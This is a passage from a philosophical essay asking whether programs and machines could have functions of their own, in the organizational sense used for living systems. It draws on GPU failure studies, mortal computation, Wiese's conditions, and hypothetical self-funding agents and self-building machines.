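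An early version of *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) analyses two and a half years of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with several kinds of GPU, including the H100. GPUs are the processors that do most of the computation in training AI models. Some of their hardware errors caused users' programs to fail. Errors in the links between GPUs didn't always do so, which the paper attributes to mechanisms that detect an error and try again. It projects that larger systems would need 5–20% more GPUs than the work required, to allow for failures.

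The same study found that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware. This is slightly surprising, because the memory's contents would vanish soonest without upkeep. Constant refreshing and error correction may partly explain it. Bich similarly says that organisms are resilient despite their fragile components because they keep replacing and repairing them.

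*From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report on training a language model with 504 GPUs, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes. That sounds like very unstable hardware. But if each of N chips runs for an average of M hours between failures, a failure occurs somewhere in the cluster about every

M/N

hours. Half an hour for 100,000 chips means 50,000 hours for each one, which is nearly six years. The more fragile thing is the job, because training keeps the chips so closely in step that one failure can interrupt all of them.

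Other evidence counts against assuming that hardware will keep working. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month in its AI clusters, and that dealing with failures took up 56% of the time Meta spent training OPT-175B. According to *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026), studies of real systems have found failure rates well above vendors' specifications.

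Moreno's first contrast is therefore too simple, although most chips still last far longer than most proteins. But unreliable hardware isn't necessarily precarious, since a chip often wears out because of its activity, not for lack of it. Current slowly moves metal atoms along the wires, and repeated heating and cooling strains the joints. The same chip would probably last longer switched off in a dry drawer, whereas stopping a mouse's heart would not preserve the mouse. Mossio and Bich also observe that a computer's components don't disintegrate when someone takes the machine apart.

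Moreno's second contrast holds up better. *SIGMA* (2025) says that faults in newly introduced AI processors often require experts to search through logs by hand. Programs are taking over some of this work. *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* describes C4, a system that identifies faulty components during training and starts an automatic recovery. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) presents Falcon, which uses monitoring data to warn about a GPU before anyone files a maintenance ticket.

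A maintenance ticket still leaves the hardware repair to someone else. *ReviveMoE* cites the fact that many of IBM's failures needed repair by the vendor as a reason to develop recovery methods that work without the failed part. A robot could install spare parts from a shelf, but it would run out of them unless a factory made more.

### The missing link

Suppose one server runs the self-refreshing program, with routines for error correction and cooling as well. Draw an arrow from each thing to whatever it helps to make or maintain:

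- The refresh routine has arrows to every routine in memory, including itself, because it preserves the charges that they consist of.
- The error-correction routine has arrows to the same routines, because it reverses errors in those charges.
- The cooling routine has an arrow to the chips, because it slows their wear.
- The chips have arrows to all the routines, which run on them.
- A factory has an arrow to the chips, because it made them.

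The server's routines move charge around its chips, but however long they run, they do not help to make the chips or the factory that produces them. In the simplified bacterium described earlier, by contrast, the ribosomes and membrane help to make each other.

The cooling routine does affect the chips it runs on, but it's doubtful whether this is enough for closure, because cooling slows damage to the chips without making or repairing anything. The chips don't depend on the routine for their existence, just as a riverbed in the water cycle doesn't depend for its existence on the river that carves it. If the cooling failed, the chips would normally slow down or switch themselves off but would still exist, so the routine keeps them running rather than keeping them in existence. This difference may not matter much to someone who thinks the heart of an indestructible dog still has a function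 because the dog needs it to run.

The chips enable the routines but hardly depend on them, and a better way around this problem is to treat the chips as part of the surroundings. Bich says that a system with closure determines "a subset of its own conditions of existence, not all of them". Finding such a system requires only a minimal loop of constraints that depend on one another. He also describes a rule from ecosystem research that something belongs to the system only if it both depends on other constraints in the system and enables them. Under this rule, the chips could count as boundary conditions, like the slope under the river.

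This leaves a set of routines, made of charges, that seem to maintain one another. The charges also fit the definition of a constraint, because the charge on a transistor's gate lets current through or blocks it, and the current doesn't use up the charge.

The requirement that a system build its own material parts is harder for a running program to meet, because the program doesn't make the transistors that hold its charges. The same charges on an unshaped lump of silicon wouldn't direct anything. The electrons could be compared to the iron in an enzyme, which no cell makes, but the cell does make the protein that holds the iron. The nearest natural comparison may be the autocatalytic network in a rock pore, and even that makes new molecules.

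The self-refreshing program has a flow of energy and a need for upkeep, but its lack of self-construction counts against it. If self-construction weren't required, it would be hard to deny that the refresh routine has a function of its own. The routine that sorts names for an address book would still have only the function that people assigned to it, because sorting names does nothing to keep the charges in place.

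### Organisms that need outside support

A server's need for a power station doesn't by itself rule out closure, since a system with closure can still depend on its surroundings, as Bich and *A Matter of Time* both point out. Many organisms also depend on upkeep they can't provide, so it may seem unfair to count software's dependence on a factory against it.

A patient on a ventilator depends on a machine much as a running program does, and either may stop within minutes if someone cuts the power. But while the power is on, the patient's cells use the oxygen to renew the body that takes it in. The ventilator, like a pacemaker, is not part of the body by Boden's standard, because metabolism didn't make it.

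Human cells in a laboratory dish need even more attention. Technicians keep them at 37 °C, replace the liquid around them every few days, and move some to a new dish when the old one fills up. Without this care the cells would soon die, so they depend on technicians at least as much as a server does. But the cells build their own parts from the sugar, amino acids and other nutrients that technicians supply. A fast-growing cell makes roughly its own weight in membranes, proteins and other parts in about a day, and then divides.

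*Buchnera*, a bacterium that can live only inside the cells of aphids, is a harder case. Shuji Shigenobu and colleagues published its genome in 2000 and found that it lacks regulator genes and genes for making phospholipids, the main fats of its membrane. It presumably gets the phospholipids from the aphid. *Buchnera* therefore fits badly with a requirement to make one's own boundary, and perhaps with Bich's emphasis on regulation. But it still makes its own ribosomes and many of its enzymes, which help to make one another.

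Human mitochondria, which make most of our cells' ATP, descend from free-living bacteria but now make only 13 of their thousand or so kinds of protein and import the rest. Bich suggests that mitochondria may have lost closure and become parts of the host cell's organization, whereas today's endosymbionts may keep their own closure while joining a larger one. An ordinary software process, unlike a person, lacks closure, so it isn't a symbiont of people on Moreno's account, in which both partners are already systems with closure.

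These cases suggest that dependence is partly a matter of degree. A cell in a dish makes or repairs a large share of its indispensable constraints, *Buchnera* a smaller share, and a mitochondrion a very small one. Any minimum share required for a system to have functions of its own, such as a half, would be arbitrary. A process on an ordinary server, however, makes or repairs none of its indispensable constraints if we count only the physical structures that direct the currents, so it has no loop of construction. That is a difference in kind, but a small change might remove it. If a machine made just two of its own components, and needed each to make the other, it would be hard to exclude the machine and still include *Buchnera*.

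Software could also have a function as part of something larger. If the system includes the technicians, the power station and the chip factory, the graph can close, because the factory uses software to make chips, and chips run the software. Moreno argues that if a cell didn't make its own constraints, we would have to look for another system that did, then for whatever made that system, and so on. For a chip, this search soon leads to people, who do make their own parts. But the program's function would then be its contribution to the industry or society that includes it, much as a mitochondrion's function is to make ATP for the cell. A routine that sorts orders for chips could have such a function without doing anything for the program it belongs to, and deleting an obsolete program could serve the larger system just as well as running it. It would also be hard to say where this system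 ends, since the supply chain for a chip involves thousands of companies. Bich reports a similar criticism of the organizational account of ecosystems, that closure may be impossible to identify except in special cases with a few species in a small space, such as a bromeliad plant and the spiders that live on it.

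## Computing designed to perish with its hardware or to pay for its own running

In 2022, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to develop neural networks, proposed mortal computation, which gives up the separation between software and hardware. An ordinary trained network is a list of weights that anyone can load into another machine of the same design to get the same behaviour. Hinton calls this immortal computation, because what the network has learned survives the loss of any one machine. In mortal computation, the weights work only on the device that learned them, so the computation, in a phrase quoted in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), "dies with the hardware".

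Tying a program to one device would remove the feature of computers that Jaeger's argument partly depends on. Such a program also sounds more like an organism than one that anyone can reload. But a program running on an ordinary server fell short mainly because it makes none of its own material parts, and that may still be true of a program tied to one device.

### Learning the quirks of one device

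Hinton's main reason was to save electricity. A digital chip multiplies two numbers by switching many transistors fully on or off. An analogue circuit can do it with a single component, because a voltage V across a component of conductance G drives a current GV. Where wires join, their currents add. The difficulty is that no two manufactured components are exactly alike.

Suppose that component i on one chip conducts 1 + aᵢ times as much as its setting wᵢ says it should. For inputs xᵢ, the chip's output is

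y = Σ (1 + aᵢ)wᵢxᵢ

If engineers train the chip by measuring its real output, learning adjusts each setting until (1 + aᵢ)wᵢ has a useful value, and nobody needs to know what aᵢ is. But if someone copies the settings to a second chip with errors bᵢ, every useful value gets multiplied by

(1 + bᵢ)/(1 + aᵢ)

If a component conducts 20% too much on the first chip and its counterpart on the second conducts 20% too little, the copied weight will be a third too small. With millions of weights wrong by different amounts, the second chip's answers may be worthless.

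Engineers could measure such simple errors and correct the copy, but real devices also have effects that nobody has listed. In the 1990s, Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure a small area of a reprogrammable chip so that it could tell a low tone from a high one. The circuit relied on some cells that had no wired path to its output. It worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip, which shows that copying can fail partially. Hinton also points out that a second device can learn to imitate the first one's answers, and so do roughly what the first does without copying its settings.

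A device can be impossible to copy without doing anything to maintain itself. For example, nobody could exactly reproduce the cracks in a broken windowpane, but the cracks do nothing to hold the glass in its frame. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* acknowledges that there is no constructive definition of mortal computation yet, and defines a computation as mortal if and only if it isn't immortal. Ordinary programs count as immortal because a compiler can translate them for any processor with the right set of instructions. This definition rules out only that kind of portability, so it doesn't settle whether the device maintains itself.

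Hinton's chip doesn't seem to meet any of the three physical conditions. It uses electricity but does nothing to maintain the supply. It changes its settings but doesn't make its own components. And many analogue memory devices hold their settings for years without power, so a trained chip could sit in a drawer and still work afterwards. What the chip learns is mortal because it is lost when the hardware fails, but it isn't precarious because it could last without the chip running.

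### Machines that regulate themselves

In *Mortal Computation* (2023), Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston call for computers that act to keep their own bodies in working order, as animals do. *Soul Computing* (2026) summarizes their idea as a system that must exchange matter and energy with its surroundings and whose primary objective is to obtain energy and resist interference.

Ororbia and Friston rely on Friston's free energy principle. Roughly, the principle is that anything that keeps itself distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were predicting its sensory input and acting to make those predictions come true. "Free energy" here is a statistical quantity, an upper limit on how surprising the sensory input is. It differs from the Gibbs free energy (G) used in chemistry, so a system can reduce it without any chemical reactions.

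Di Paolo and colleagues doubt that the free energy principle accounts for self-production. Friston starts from a system that has settled into a steady state, where the chance of finding it in any particular condition no longer changes. He treats staying in this state as maintaining structure, and claims that autopoiesis follows. They reply that he relies on a broad analogy and never considers the definition of autopoiesis, which requires self-production and not just stability. Nave (2022), in *Every body’s gotta eat*, similarly objects that a pendulum also returns to a stable state after a push.

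These objections seem right about the principle, but they don't rule out adding self-production to a machine. Ororbia and Friston treat much of the design as unfinished. They ask which basic maintenance functions a mortal computer would need and how poor "health" would arise in one. They also ask whether researchers could develop such computers in simulated surroundings, and what errors this would introduce. A simulation might be good enough for testing a design, but simulated wear causes no physical damage.

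Living cells already have maintenance functions. In 2022, Brett Kagan, Friston and their colleagues reported that neurons in a dish got better at a simple version of the video game Pong when a missed ball led to unpredictable electrical signals. In 2025, Cortical Labs, the company where Kagan works, launched the CL1, a computer with human neurons growing on a chip. The company says the CL1's life-support system can keep the neurons alive for up to six months.

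What the neurons learn is mortal in Hinton's sense, and the cells also make their own proteins and membranes and would decay if they stopped. The cells themselves therefore meet all three conditions. A protein that pumps sodium out of a neuron has a function of its own because it helps keep the neuron alive. But if the cells get nutrients whether or not the paddle in Pong hits the ball, the pattern of firing that moves the paddle does nothing to feed them, and hitting the ball looks like a function that the experimenters assigned.

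### Wiese on organisms and conventional computers

The philosopher Wanja Wiese uses the free energy principle to compare a conscious organism with a conventional computer that performs the same computation. He asks what artificial consciousness might require, so his conclusions may not apply to functions. Two of the differences he describes are easy to confuse.

One condition, which Wiese calls the causal-flow condition, concerns which physical states act on which. A conventional computer keeps its memory separate from its processor. If it simulates an animal, the numbers that represent the animal's brain, senses and surroundings are all stored in memory, and one number can affect another only when the processor reads the first and rewrites the second. In a real animal, the sense organs and the brain act on each other without a processor in between.

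The other difference concerns what keeps the system in existence. On Wiese's account, an organism continues to exist partly because of the computations its body carries out. This is the existential condition, and it is close to Mossio and colleagues' claim that a self-maintaining system needs its own activity to exist. A memory chip does not meet the condition, because it would exist whatever numbers it held.

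Wiese thinks that causal flow is a plausible candidate for a requirement for consciousness, but that the existential condition may be too strong. He therefore doesn't conclude that only self-sustaining machines could be conscious. He also says that a computer without separate memory and processing units might have the right causal flow.

The organizational theory of function depends more on the existential condition than on the causal-flow condition. In Hinton's analogue chip, the components that store the weights also do the multiplying, so the chip might satisfy the causal-flow condition, but its existence still wouldn't depend on anything it computed.

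### Agents that pay for their computing

A program that had to earn the money to keep running might come closer to meeting the existential condition, even on ordinary hardware. For example, a hypothetical software agent could write product descriptions for small shops and pay for its server out of its fees. If its account were empty, the hosting company would stop the process and delete its files.

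If the agent earns less than its server costs and pays the difference from its savings, it is like the animal living partly on its reserves, and it survives only if its income rises fast enough. We could apply Barandiaran's verdicts to its sales routine and call the routine subfunctional if income rises too slowly. The routine also fits Larry Wright's formula, since it is still there partly because it has earned money.

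The agent does more to secure its own energy than the self-refreshing program did, because its earnings help keep its electricity supplied. It depends on what its customers want, but some organisms also depend on how others respond to them, as a cuckoo chick does on the birds it begs from.

The cuckoo chick, however, builds its own body from its food, while the agent's money buys time on a machine that other people built. Even if the agent could afford to order new chips, a factory would still make them, just as a patient who pays for a pacemaker hasn't grown one. If we counted the factory as part of the system, the routines would again have their functions in a larger organization, not in the agent.

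Nave discusses a real installation with a similar dependence on its own success. Britain's Electricity Control Centre balances supply and demand on the grid, and it runs on electricity itself. If it failed badly enough to cause a blackout, it would stop once its backup generators ran out. But its transistors and copper wires would survive, and it could resume work when the power returned. Nave says the centre depends on its own activity to keep operating, whereas a living cell also depends on its activity to keep existing.

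If the hosting company only switched off the agent's server, the agent would be in the same position as the control centre, because it could be restarted from its stored files. Deleting the files prevents a restart. The case for calling the agent precarious therefore depends largely on the rule about deletion.

### Deletion and decay

The hosting company can waive its rule and keep the files, and the stored agent can then last for years without earning any money. Someone would have to supply electricity to keep it running as well, but the agent wouldn't have to do any work. A zookeeper can likewise excuse an animal from finding its own food, but nobody can excuse it from digesting the food and using it to repair its body.

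Some rules would be hard to waive. For example, the company could put the account under an automatic contract that nobody has the power to change. So it may be better to ask what happens if everyone else does nothing. If the deletion program crashes, the files stay where they are, whereas an unfed animal starves without anyone having to act. McShaffrey and colleagues drew this distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic limits for simulated cells.

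A defender of the agent can reply that organisms also live under conditions set by others. A farmer may kill hens that stop laying. Some bacteria live in soybean roots and turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use. In an experiment reported in 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced nearly all the nitrogen around some of these bacteria with argon, so the bacteria could provide the plant with almost nothing. They had about half as many offspring as bacteria in normal air, apparently because the plant had reduced their oxygen supply. If a condition set by somebody else made a system's survival irrelevant to function, the survival of these bacteria would be irrelevant too.

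This reply shows that it doesn't matter much who sets a condition. But the bacteria would still have to renew their own membranes and enzymes if the plant gave them more, and a hen spared from slaughter would still have to eat. Once the hosting company drops its rule, the stored agent no longer has to do any work to last.

An engineer could change this by keeping the only copy of the agent in dynamic memory and having that memory refreshed only if the agent pays for it. If the agent earned too little, the charges that store it would leak away without anyone deleting it. This is real decay, and the agent's earnings would help prevent it. Ordinary hardware might therefore meet a version of the conditions on energy and decay, but the agent would still be an arrangement of charges on chips it had no part in making.

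### Routes to agency outside biology

In *A Matter of Time*, a June 2026 preprint, Amahury López-Díaz and Carlos Gershenson argue that agency requires more than functional parts. On their theory, an agent must regenerate its own constraints and also use expectations it has produced itself to change how it deals with its surroundings. They call the theory "substrate-neutral but organizationally demanding" and allow that a synthetic, nonliving system could be an agent.

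López-Díaz and Gershenson point out that a trained language model by itself doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, sensors or training. In a chart of hypotheses about different systems, they give it the same profile as a virus outside its host, which also lacks the machinery to rebuild itself. But they think a language model could become part of a larger physical system that did regenerate its own constraints, in which case the agent would be the whole system rather than the model.

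They describe no single series of stages that every system must go through. Something that copies itself with a host's help, or a machine whose goals come from outside, can meet some conditions and lack others. Making other things isn't enough for autonomy, since a factory can make robots without being autonomous.

One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, shows how much depends on where the system ends. It covers the structures that connect a system's signals to its actions, and gives the share of them that the system maintains for itself:

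SCI = Σ Wᵢmᵢuᵢ / Σ Wᵢ

Here Wᵢ is how important structure i is to the system's survival, mᵢ is 1 if processes inside the system maintain it and 0 if not, and uᵢ is 1 if disturbing it disrupts the link between sensing and control. Suppose the paying agent relies on a processor, a network card and two routines, all equally important. If it repairs only the routines, it scores 0.5. If the system is defined to include the chip factory and the technicians, it could score 1. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat the measure as preliminary and say that no single score is enough. They recommend stating the boundary in advance, but that doesn't settle which boundary is right.

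They use the word "neomachines" for constructed systems that partly produce their own means of sensing and control. Their candidates include xenobots, which are built from living cells and organize much of their own behaviour. As a general technology, neomachines remain a goal. A digital model of closure would not count as a neomachine, because the physical material itself has to help make and repair the constraints.

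*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) is more pessimistic. It follows Rosen in arguing that even an AI system that could truly anticipate events would need outside agents to build and maintain the parts that do the anticipating. This seems a fair description of existing AI. The preprint also claims there is a mathematical proof that living organization can't be reduced to mechanism, but Rosen's proof is disputed. Without it, the need for outside builders is a fact about the machines people have made so far, and a machine that built and repaired its own anticipatory parts would be an exception.

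### What a design would need

A design that met all three conditions could start from John von Neumann's universal constructor, an imaginary machine that can build any other machine from a description on a tape. Given a description of itself, it builds a copy, including the tape. Von Neumann worked this out on a grid of squares, where parts need no raw materials. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* argues that a physical version would have to take in energy and matter and have a constructive metabolism, meaning processes that use them to make parts.

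To have intrinsic function, the machine would have to make several of the structures it can't work without, and these would have to help make one another. Its computing would also have to help make them, for example by finding fuel and controlling the furnace that makes new circuits. The machine wouldn't need to make a complete copy of itself, and it could buy or scavenge some components, as *Buchnera* gets fats from its aphid.

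The condition on decay makes this harder. If a machine has mass M and its parts last an average time τ, it has to make and fit new parts at a rate of about

M/τ

A 1,000-kilogram machine must replace 10 kilograms of parts a day if its parts last 100 days, but only about 27 grams a day if they last 100 years. Engineers therefore have good reason to use durable parts, but more durable parts make the machine more like the steelworks, which would stay intact if somebody switched it off. A machine would be more likely to meet this condition if it could make only perishable parts for itself.

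Whether such a machine would still be software depends on how it stored its instructions. If what it had learned worked only on its own handmade circuits, it couldn't be installed elsewhere, and the machine would be more like an animal with a nervous system than a program. But the machine wouldn't have to be mortal in Hinton's sense. Genes have functions in a cell even though people can copy their sequences. In 2010, Daniel Gibson, Craig Venter and their colleagues built a bacterial genome from a sequence stored on a computer and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the new genome's control.

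A self-building machine could likewise run an ordinary program that anyone could copy. A routine that controlled the furnace used to make new circuits would be software, and it would also have a function of its own as part of the machine. A copy on a laptop would have no such function because, with no furnace to control, it would do nothing to maintain the laptop.
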